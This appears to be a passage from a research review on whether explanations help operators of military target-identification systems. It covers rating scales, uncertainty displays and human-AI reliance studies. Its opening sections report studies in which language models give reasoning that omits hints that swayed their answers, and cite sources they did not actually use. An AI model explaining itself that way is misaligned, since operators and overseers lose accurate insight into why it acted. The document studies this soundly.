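Researchers can test written explanations by adding something to the input that changes the answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this method. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to reasoning tasks, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned them. In a military equivalent, every earlier example in the prompt would end in "hostile". The model might then label a new vehicle "hostile" as well, with an explanation that cites only the tube on its back.

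Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's written reasoning by adding mistakes or paraphrasing it (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). The model's answer depended heavily on the reasoning on some tasks and very little on others. Larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

Developers have since trained models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

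Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also depended on the hint. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when told that the answer had been obtained through unauthorised access, but only 35.5% of the time when told that they had given the same answer before.

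DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests the score was higher because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the scoring was more generous. A different way of scoring the same cases raised the overall average to 82.6%. These rates depend too much on the method for any one of them to be quoted as the rate for language models, but even under the most generous scoring, about one in six influenced answers did not acknowledge the hint.

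An operator would probably see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Asking for disclosure may not fix this. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, planted hints in questions put to 11 models, which mentioned them in 20.7% of trials. This rate is not comparable with Young's because it counts every trial with a hint, even if the hint had no effect. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to report any hint raised the rate to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. The 100% and 68.2% figures are doubtful because the scoring relied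 on words such as "hint" and "notice", so a reply of "I notice no hints" would have counted as a report.

Other objections apply to the method as a whole. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation that cites the launcher's tube and speed but omits a colleague's suggestion may still be accurate about what it includes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single run is not conclusive.

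*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tested whether a model's explanations help others predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Explanations from every main model tested raised the accuracy of these predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the best corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The explanation "launcher, because of the long tube" would be useful in this sense if it led an operator to expect mistakes with water tankers. Written explanations thus contain some information about the model, but too little to settle why it gave a particular answer.

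### Checking citations

A citation can fail because the document does not support the sentence, or because the model did not use the document even though it supports the sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish these failures and call the second "post-rationalization". In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

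Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated that experiment with better controls on a small language model. The model received five passages, answered a question and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman television episode, although the article was still available.

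This happened for 9% to 15% of cited sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. It never happened without the four added words. Three versions of the model that developers had trained further to search for correct answers did no better. With military reports, a model may cite whichever report repeats the wording of the conclusion, and that report may only be repeating another source.

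Studies of how often cited sources support the claims attached to them have produced very different numbers. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports with links to web pages. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right subject, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the cited claims. Support declined as the models searched more. When the researchers raised the limit from 2 search operations to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Another language model judged the claims and counted uncertain cases as failures, which probably lowered the scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy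 ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where such errors arise. They studied three research systems in which several language-model agents pass text to one another, and compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. Agents that summarised a single document made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. In the third system, an agent that summarised all the documents found by a search made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. Agents that copied passages word for word rarely made mistakes. An analyst's display would be safer if it quoted the relevant line of the informant's report than if it paraphrased several reports.

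### From general models to fused sensor data

No published faithfulness test of a fielded military fusion system is known, though armed forces may have run secret tests. MSTAR shows real military vehicles, but it is a research dataset of unfused data from a single type of sensor.

The methods transfer easily to fusion systems, since anyone who can rerun one can delete the radar track, plant a false report or randomise the video model. Fusion adds one complication, because without the radar track the software may match the drone image to a different vehicle. The engineer therefore has to hold the matches fixed to measure the radar's influence on the label, and let the software redo them to measure its influence on the whole picture.

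Rates such as 69.7%, measured on exam questions, film posters and encyclopaedia articles, do not predict how a military display will perform, because that material differs too much from radar tracks and intercepts. The kinds of failure are more likely to recur, because they have appeared across many models and tasks. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness depends heavily on both the model and the dataset, which is a reason to test each military system on its own data.

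Within a fusion system, these results matter least for a Bayesian calculation, because its recorded likelihood ratios show what each source contributed. The doubts about overlays apply to the neural network that supplies the likelihood ratio for the video. The doubts about written accounts apply to any language model that describes the result, and most strongly to one that does the fusion itself.

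### Should operators rely on generated explanations?

These results support an argument against relying on explanations. Readers cannot see when an explanation is unfaithful, because it may still be fluent, give the right answer and cite a real document, and an operator with time for only a glance and one question cannot investigate. A persuasive explanation should therefore not make an operator more confident in a label. Javadov and colleagues similarly conclude that, in safety-related uses, a model's own claim to have sufficient evidence should not replace tests of its behaviour.

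One reply is that software, rather than the operator, can check some explanations against logs. Before an explanation appears, the software can compare its figures with the log and repeat the calculation leaving out each source in turn to confirm which mattered most. With three sources, this takes three extra runs. If the log is complete, the argument fails for explanations that consist of logged values or repeated calculations. The reply is weaker for chains of language models, because the checker would itself make mistakes. The automatic checker that Hirsch and colleagues built to compare each agent's sentences with its inputs agreed exactly with human judges on 76% of sentences.

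Another reply is that a flawed explanation may still expose a bad input. Shaya reports that Heiligers and Huizing applied GradCAM to an MSTAR network that was 97.6% accurate and found that it relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) tested whether overlays could reveal false radar reflections added to images to fool three classifiers. Overlays of the 10 most important pixels included between 23.5% and 73.6% of the false reflections, and overlays of 50 pixels included between 54.9% and 90.7%. The overlays missed some of the false reflections, but without them an operator would have had no sign of the deception.

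This reply justifies using an explanation to doubt a label rather than to trust it. Suppose a label has an 80% probability of being correct, and the overlay falls on the background for 30% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. An overlay on the background then lowers the probability to 40%, while an overlay on the vehicle raises it only to 84%. The benefit depends on the operator noticing where the overlay falls.

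| Kind of explanation | Can someone check it against a log? | Can it expose a bad input? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence ranking or counterfactual | Yes, by repeating the calculation | Yes, if it includes an input that the operator has reason to doubt |
| Provenance narrative or text from a template | Yes, for everything the system recorded | Yes, for example an old or repeated report |
| Highlighting | No, but engineers can run deletion and randomisation tests | Yes, if it falls on the background or a false signal |
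| Similar cases | Only how closely they match | Yes, if they look unlike the new image |
| Citations | Only whether the document was among the inputs | Yes, if someone opens the document |
| Language model's free account | No, but engineers can delete the inputs it credits | Sometimes, but it may omit the input that mattered |

The argument is strongest against free accounts. They are the easiest explanations to read, but their wording doesn't show which ones are faithful. Designers could show them to operators only after software has tested their claims. In the radar track example, one rerun without the radar would have been enough to reject the sentence.

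## Experiments on how people read reliability and confidence ratings

A rating such as "usually reliable" helps only if the reader interprets it roughly as the rater intended. Researchers have tested whether readers do so since the 1960s, mostly using the system NATO forces use to rate reports from informants, intercepts and other intelligence sources.

### The Admiralty Code

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a system that gives each report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information.

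| Source reliability | Information credibility |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

Suppose an informant whose earlier reports nearly all proved correct now reports a missile launcher, and no other source confirms or contradicts the report. An intelligence officer might rate it A3. If the same report came from a source with a poor record but an independent intercept confirmed it, the rating might be E1. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement, so they are not the lowest grades. A new informant, even an honest one, gets an F.

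Under NATO doctrine, officers should rate source reliability and information credibility independently, since a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true. The officer who assigns a rating often does not know the analyst who reads it. Researchers study assigning and reading ratings separately because either person can make a mistake.

Under the US Army manual current in the early 1970s, the letter rated reliability, an estimate of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. The number rated credibility, which the manual called "accuracy" and defined as the probability that the report being rated is true given all the other available information. The number is therefore already the result of some fusion. If an officer rates the informant's report 2 because a drone video shows a launcher, and software then treats the 2 as evidence separate from the video,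 the software counts the video twice.

### How officers assign ratings

The earliest field evidence comes from Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), who studied the ratings on reports in a US Army exercise with an early computer system for tactical information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, summarises their results. Fewer than half of the reports had a rating. Of the ratings officers gave, 87% were matching pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). A1 and B2 together made up 80%, and B2 alone made up 74%.

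Some of these matches would occur by chance, because officers used B and 2 so often. If they had given 80% of reports a B and, independently, 80% a 2, roughly two-thirds of the ratings would have matched. The actual figure is well above that, so the officers probably linked the scales. The concentration on B2 is also a problem, because a rating given to three out of four reports does little to help a reader choose among them.

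The letters and numbers should agree more often than not, because an informant who is usually right is more likely to be right this time. It is a mistake, though, to derive the number from the letter without checking the report against other information. In a rating of B2, the 2 would then add nothing to the B, but a reader may take it as a second reason to believe the report. A 1978 study by Miron and colleagues suggests that raters make this mistake, since they used source reliability as a clue to credibility but not the other way round.

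Officers also find it hard to assign the ratings correctly. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, officers on an intelligence course differed from their instructors' answers about one time in seven for reliability and about half the time for credibility. A flow diagram that led them through the decision with simple questions did not improve their ratings. *Impact of Feedback on Accuracy of Confidence Levels Assigned by Interpreters*, a US Army study, tested whether image interpreters judge the value of their own reports better when a simulated computer system shows them how well they have done.

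### What 37 captains took the ratings to mean

Samet studied how US Army captains read ratings. The captains were near the end of a career course for intelligence officers and completed the same set of tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 officers who attended both sessions because their answers formed incoherent patterns, so the results for the remaining 37 may overstate how consistent officers are.

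In one task, each officer read that the enemy would definitely attack one of two camps and had to choose the more likely target. One report named camp X and the other named camp Y, and the reports differed only in their ratings. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the more reliable source and the other had the more credible information, for example A3 for X and C1 for Y. The officers favored the more credible information in 72% of choices in the first session and 78% in the second. Only one officer mostly favored the more reliable source in both sessions.

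In another task, they gave the probability that a report with a particular rating was true. These are some of the averages:

| | 1: confirmed | 3: possibly true | 5: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: completely reliable** | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| **E: unreliable** | About 75% | 40% | 14% |

Across the whole grid, one step down in credibility lowered the probability by about 15 percentage points, and one step down in reliability lowered it by about 7.

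The officers largely agreed on the order of the ratings. The average correlation between two officers' rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But they disagreed widely on how likely a report with a given rating was to be true. For a typical rating, the highest and lowest answers were 45 percentage points apart. For E1, the answers ranged from about a third to 100%. Officers who saw only the words "possibly true" had a similar spread, giving probabilities from 40% to 80%, although they could consult the manual's definitions.

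Individual officers also contradicted themselves. Samet compared each choice between camps with the probabilities the same officer had given the two ratings. Choosing the A3 camp over the C1 camp counted as consistent if the officer had given A3 the higher probability, ambiguous if he had given both the same, and inconsistent if he had given A3 the lower one. *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Samet's results as showing that a third of the cases were ambiguous or inconsistent and that the vast majority of officers were inconsistent at least some of the time.

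That one-third figure needs some qualification. An officer who thinks two ratings are equally good still has to choose one, so an ambiguous answer is not a contradiction. Samet also tested only the hardest pairs. The 25 ratings from A1 to E5 form 300 pairs, and the study left out the 200 in which one rating is at least as good as the other on both scales. If the officers had made no mistakes on those, the rate over all pairs would be about 11%. The hard pairs still matter most in practice, because choosing an A1 report over a C3 one is easy.

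A further task showed that the officers disagreed about how the two scales relate. They imagined that a computer fault had deleted one half of a rating and estimated the missing half from the other. Ten of the 37 gave all six possibilities the same chance, as though the two halves were unrelated. The other 27 expected the halves to match. When Samet asked whether they could judge the two scales independently, 24 answered no.

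### Analysts and non-experts fifty years later

Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test with 74 intelligence analysts, 52 from Canada and 22 from Britain, and repeated it with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Only 62% of the analysts were familiar with the two scales. Everyone studied the scales first and had to answer two questions about them correctly.

Each participant then judged six ratings. Four were the extreme combinations A1, A5, E1 and E5. The other two were intermediate, either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. The participants saw no reports, only the ratings, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to answer four questions about a piece of information with each rating:

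- How accurate is it likely to be?
- How informative would it be?
- How trustworthy is it?
- How likely would you be to use it in your analysis?

Participants answered the questions on accuracy, informativeness and use twice, in separate blocks, so that the researchers could measure how much each person's judgements changed.

Both scales had large effects of about the same size. Better credibility raised the judgements more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones, which suggests that participants did not simply add the two ratings.

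The researchers then compared mirror-image ratings. The analysts judged E1 (an unreliable source with confirmed information) to be more accurate than A5 (a completely reliable source with improbable information). The effect size, d, was 0.27, meaning that the average difference between the two judgments was about a quarter of the standard deviation of that difference across analysts. If the differences followed a bell curve, about 61% of analysts would have rated E1 as more accurate and 39% would have favored A5.

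This is weak evidence that analysts give more weight to credibility. The effect did not appear when the analysts compared A3 with C1 or C5 with E3, or in any of the non-experts' comparisons. Four questions and three pairs made 12 comparisons, so one result of that size could easily arise by chance.

The result for trustworthiness is stronger. Analysts rated the information from the more reliable source as more trustworthy in all three pairs, and non-experts did so in two of the three. Although the question was about the information, "trustworthy" evidently made people think of the source. An operator asked on a display whether a report is "trustworthy" may therefore answer differently from one asked whether it is "accurate", even if the rating beside the report is the same.

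For every rating that Kelly and colleagues tested, judged accuracy predicted whether an analyst would use the information. The other two qualities seldom predicted use after accounting for accuracy. Non-experts also considered informativeness in most cases.

These results differ from Samet's 1975 results, in which credibility clearly counted for more than reliability. Kelly and colleagues suggest that context may explain the difference, because Samet attached his ratings to plausible reports of an attack, while they used ratings alone. Their participants may have treated the two scales equally because they had no other information to use.

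### Are conflicting ratings harder to judge?

*Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people find conflicting ratings, such as A5, harder to judge than consistent ones, such as A1. Small groups of analysts judged the same ratings twice, and their answers changed more when the letter and number conflicted than when they agreed.

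Kelly and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, concluded that the scoring rule may have produced this result. A person's two answers can differ less when they are near the end of the scale. Two answers that average 95 can differ by at most 10 points (90 and 100), but two that average 50 can differ by 100. People rate A1 very high and E5 very low, while their ratings of A5 and E1 fall nearer the middle. The earlier rule tended to give smaller errors for extreme answers, so A1 and E5 would look more repeatable even if people found them no easier.

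The new rule calculates the change in two scaled forms and keeps the larger, which mildly penalises extreme answers. With this rule, the analysts' judgements were most repeatable for partly conflicting ratings such as A3, less so for fully conflicting ones such as A5, and least so for matching ones. Among non-experts, the only clear difference was that judgements were more repeatable for partly conflicting ratings than for fully conflicting ones. When the researchers also rescored the 2023 data, from 57 people, the advantage of matching ratings disappeared. The average error was 0.20 for partly conflicting ratings, 0.23 for fully conflicting ones and 0.30 for matching ones.

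This does not show that matching ratings are harder to judge, because the only matching ratings in the new experiments were A1 and E5. These are the two most extreme ratings, and the new rule counts against extreme answers, whereas the old one favoured them. C3 allows a fairer comparison because it matches but attracts answers near the middle of the scale. In the 2023 data, C3 had an error of 0.16, compared with 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant. This gives the original idea some support, but Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and want a larger study with ratings that attract equally extreme answers.

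Some people were also more consistent than others. Analysts whose answers changed a lot for one kind of rating tended to change them for the others too, although this pattern was weaker among non-experts. Scores on a test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer did not predict which non-experts would be consistent.

### Consistent with what?

All these experiments measure whether people agree with themselves or with one another. They can't show whether anyone read a rating correctly, because the reports were imaginary and had no true answer. For example, an officer who said in every task that A3 means 20% would count as consistent even if that figure were badly wrong.

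To score readers against the truth, researchers would need a large set of old reports with their original ratings and a record of which reports proved correct. If, for example, 120 of 200 reports rated A3 turned out to be true, the correct reading would be 60%, and the captains' average of 74% would be too high. The correct reading might also differ between units, if one gave a 3 to reports that another would have given a 2. No single reading of A3 would then be right for both units, and training readers would not solve the problem.

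Inconsistent answers are a sign of error even when there is no true answer to compare them with. If an analyst gives E1 a probability of 80% in the morning and 50% in the afternoon, at least one of the figures is wrong. The experiments therefore show that readers make mistakes and roughly how large those mistakes must be, but not whether the readers' estimates are too high or too low.

### Words and numbers

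The spread of answers for "possibly true" illustrates a wider problem with verbal probabilities. After the intelligence failure before the 2003 Iraq war, most intelligence organisations adopted fixed vocabularies in which each phrase stands for a range, such as 80–90% for "highly likely". Dhami and Mandel (2021), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed the research on these vocabularies and concluded that the organisations should reconsider relying on words. Numbers are harder to get from analysts, and readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them, but training can reduce both problems. Dhami and Mandel consider the weaknesses of words inherent to the approach.

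Verbal probability ratings are hard to combine, even when everyone knows the vocabulary. Suppose a vehicle is "highly likely" to be a launcher, "highly likely" to be loaded and "highly likely" to be within range of a planned flight, and these three things are independent. The probability that all three are true is 51% if each phrase means 80%, and 73% if each means 90%. A commander can't tell from the words which figure applies. Numerical ratings would remove this ambiguity and let the organisation check later how often its 80% judgements came true.

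A number can be wrong, and an analyst who writes "80%" may have no better grounds than one who writes "highly likely". When Samet asked the captains in the 1975 study how a new scale should express its ratings, 18 preferred words together with numbers, 11 numbers alone and 8 words alone.

*Visualizing Cognitive Moves for Assessing Information Perception Biases in Decision Making (2014)* describes an experiment on how wording affects a decision rather than an estimate. Participants allocated resources three times, using estimates of the minimum and maximum demand for trucks. The first time, they learned nothing about how reliable the estimates were. The second time, they read a verbal description of the reliability, such as "very high", and the third time they received a number. Allocating resources is closer to a commander's task than moving a slider. But because the number always came last,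 a change in the third round could reflect practice with the problem as well as the switch from words to a number.

### Confidence stated beside a probability

Intelligence reports often state both how probable an event is and how confident the analyst is in that estimate. Confidence can vary even when the probability is the same, since a figure of 80% may rest on ten past cases or on a thousand. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence advises analysts to assess the two independently.

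Kelly and colleagues object that a probability limits how low the confidence can sensibly be. "99%, low confidence" hardly makes sense, because a probability of 99% leaves little room for doubt. If 99% is the average of all the figures an analyst considers possible, the chance that the right figure is below 70% cannot be more than about 3%, or the average would be lower. An average of 60% sets no such limit, since the right figure could be 30% or 90%. Low confidence is therefore more informative beside a middling probability than beside an extreme one, where it is close to contradictory.

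Readers also do not seem to separate probability from confidence. Kelly and colleagues cite 2023 research by Irwin and Mandel in which both analysts and non-experts treated the two as related. An operator who sees "80%, low confidence" may mentally lower the 80%, even if the analyst had already allowed for the thin evidence in that figure. A display could avoid this by replacing the confidence rating with the reason for it, for example "80%, based on 10 similar cases". An experiment with military cadets that tested a confidence figure attached to a machine's recommendation belongs with the other studies of AI advice.

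### Displays of uncertainty

A display can also show uncertainty with position, colour or symbols. The most direct test of this for fused target labels is *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025), by Rocca, Ayanwale and colleagues at the US Military Academy at West Point. It won third prize for best paper at the academy's *2025 GEN Donald R. Keith Memorial Capstone Conference*, an event for undergraduate projects.

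Their software simulated a battle in which an AI system identified possible targets, and it displayed the results on a tactical map. In one design, a label beside each symbol always showed the probabilities of the possible identities. In the other, users saw a dot and had to hover over it to see them. The researchers paused the scenario at decision points and asked questions to measure how well users understood what was happening, known as situational awareness. The labels produced the highest awareness, and the researchers note that users did not have to do anything to see them.

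The published abstract and conclusion give this ranking but not the size of the difference. Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that they compared only two designs. Their result fits Wickens and Yeh's older finding in favour of displays that show everything. But their conclusion that effective depictions of uncertainty lead to sounder decisions goes beyond this result. A user who correctly recalls that a target has a 60% chance of being hostile has good situational awareness but may still make the wrong decision about whether to fire.

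*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, examines decisions. The study used virtual reality to simulate a headset that marks people or objects as threats. The imagined system fuses several data sources into a yes-or-no threat assessment and estimates the algorithm's epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce. The assessment and the uncertainty are hard to display well together because a red outline is a simple signal to act, while uncertainty is a reason to hesitate.

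In another US experiment on aided target recognition, the style of highlighting had little effect on how well people found and classified targets or understood the situation, although a soft highlight gave them a worse experience. This result is a reason to be cautious about studies that ask only which display users prefer.

The effect of showing uncertainty may also depend on the user's experience. In an experiment with US Marines, those who had spent a lot of time in combat operations centres made much the same choices regardless of how uncertain the enemy's strength and position were. Less experienced Marines were more likely to wait when uncertainty was high. Waiting is sensible if a drone will soon return with a better image but dangerous if the enemy is about to fire, so the experiment does not show which group decided better. But it suggests that a display tested on students or recruits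 could affect experienced staff differently.

*Decision Making Using Automated Estimates in the Classification of Novel Stimuli (2019)* examined how much people relied on a likelihood estimate when classifying things they had never seen before. Unfamiliar material makes the estimate's influence easier to measure because participants have little knowledge of their own to use. An operator who has watched the same road for a month has more knowledge to draw on and may have good reason to overrule the estimate.

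### Should armed forces replace the scales?

In 2019 Daniel Irwin and David Mandel argued that intelligence organisations should replace fixed, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the case, and they listed questions for analysts to ask routinely when evaluating information. For the launcher, useful questions would include whether the informant saw the vehicle, who else could have told him about it, and whether he gains anything if the army believes him. The answers would give a reader far more information than A3 does and show how much the rating depends on somebody's judgement, which is often hard to see from a letter and a number.

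The main argument for keeping the code is that its two characters fit on any map or message, mean the same thing in every NATO language and let software sort thousands of reports. An operator with time for only a glance can't read a page of answers. Samet found strong agreement on the order of the ratings, which is all that sorting requires.

His results also show that the shorthand fails when a commander needs a number, for example because he may strike only above a certain probability. Officers' numbers for the same rating typically differed by up to 45 points. Fusion software needs a number too. Horizon, the sonar aid described earlier, used fixed discounts of 20% for "probable" and 40% for "possible". The resulting values of 80% and 60% happen to be close to the captains' average readings of 79% for "probably true" and 61% for "possibly true". A fixed conversion makes the software consistent,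 but it is still wrong for any rater who used "possibly" to mean 40%.

Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single figure for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all the available information, including the source's record. Of his 37 officers, 21 favoured a single scale. With a single figure, readers would not have to combine the letter with the number, but they would lose information that may be needed later. If an informant turns out to be working for the enemy, analysts have to find every report that depended on his good record, which they could not do from a single figure.

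Benjamin Icard has proposed a third option, a grid of nine categories. It classifies the source as honest, imprecise or dishonest and the content as true, indeterminate or false, and describes what each combination means. Readers can recognise "dishonest source, true content" as a situation that calls for a particular kind of caution, whereas they have to work out for themselves what E1 implies. Kelly and colleagues recommend testing such alternatives against the Admiralty Code for consistency and usefulness. They also mention a proposal to have several people rate the same report and combine their answers, which would reduce the effect of any one rater's habits but take more staff time.

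Replacing the code is therefore most justified when someone has to calculate with a rating or apply a threshold to it, and least justified when someone has to decide what to read first. An organisation could keep the two-character code for sorting and attach a probability and a short reason, such as "A3, 60%, informant did not see the vehicle himself". The operator would see the code, and the analyst and the fusion software would have the probability and the reason.

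## Experiments on explanations in medicine and other civilian work

The rating experiments used imaginary reports, so researchers could not check whether readers were right. Chest X-rays and exam questions have known answers, so researchers can use them to test whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Most of these experiments are in medicine or use general tasks such as logic puzzles.

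### Telling help from persuasion

An explanation may help a person judge whether the AI is right, or it may just make the person more likely to agree. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was right and those where it was wrong:

final accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × human accuracy in those cases) + (share where it is wrong × human accuracy in those cases)

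Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each case has two possible answers. The figures are invented.

| | Human accuracy, AI right | Human accuracy, AI wrong | Final accuracy | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| With explanations | 97% | 15% | 80.6% | 94.6% |

With the explanations, people score 7 points higher on the 80% of cases where the AI is right and 35 points lower on the other 20%. They agree with the AI far more often and make slightly worse decisions overall.

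If the AI were right 95% of the time, the same explanations would raise final accuracy from 88% to 92.9%, although people would still have become much worse at catching its mistakes. The explanations would leave final accuracy unchanged if the AI were right about 83% of the time. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people judge. A rise in one of the two human accuracy figures without a fall in the other is better evidence. Comparing the team's score with the AI's own is also useful, because a team that scores higher must be correcting some of the AI's mistakes.

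Some experiments do not allow this distinction. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the advice was correct in every case, so agreeing with it more often could only raise accuracy. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Agreement is a poor measure of reliance, because a doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis did not rely on the AI for it. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing the advice, then calculate two rates:

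- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the original answer.

Someone who relied on advice perfectly would score 100% on both. Someone who always gave in would score 100% and 0%.

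*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Ten used these two rates, and another ten used an older approach that counts how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice, regardless of what they thought beforehand. In 20 of the studies, participants in at least one experiment made a decision before seeing the advice. This makes it possible to calculate the rates, but an operator normally sees the label "launcher" straight away and has no earlier answer to defend.

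The review also shows that most of this research is far from expert work. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI, which let researchers choose exactly which mistakes people saw, but real systems may make mistakes that are harder to notice.

### Explanations and team performance

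By 2020 several experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help. The AI alone scored 87.0%, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores.

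Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, some to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive and others to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short expert-written arguments for the LSAT questions.

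On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. On all three tasks, assisted groups beat both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. On the beer and LSAT tasks, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

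The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those cases right, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been correct. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

As a remedy, they also had the software give reasons for the second most likely answer as well as the first when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. With several possible answers, a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

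### Clinicians and a biased model

The tests on radar images did not settle whether people would notice when an overlay falls on the wrong part of an image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied a similar question in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

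Each clinician diagnosed two cases alone, three with a standard AI model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the models' answers. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy, no explanations | Change in accuracy, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

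With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost, but this difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even the largest gain in that range would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The overlays exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians presumably knew that bone density does not cause pneumonia, so either they did not notice where the overlay fell, or they did not realise what it implied about the answer. A military operator could make either mistake when an overlay highlights the ground beside a tank.

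### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor confidence figures significantly changed these results.

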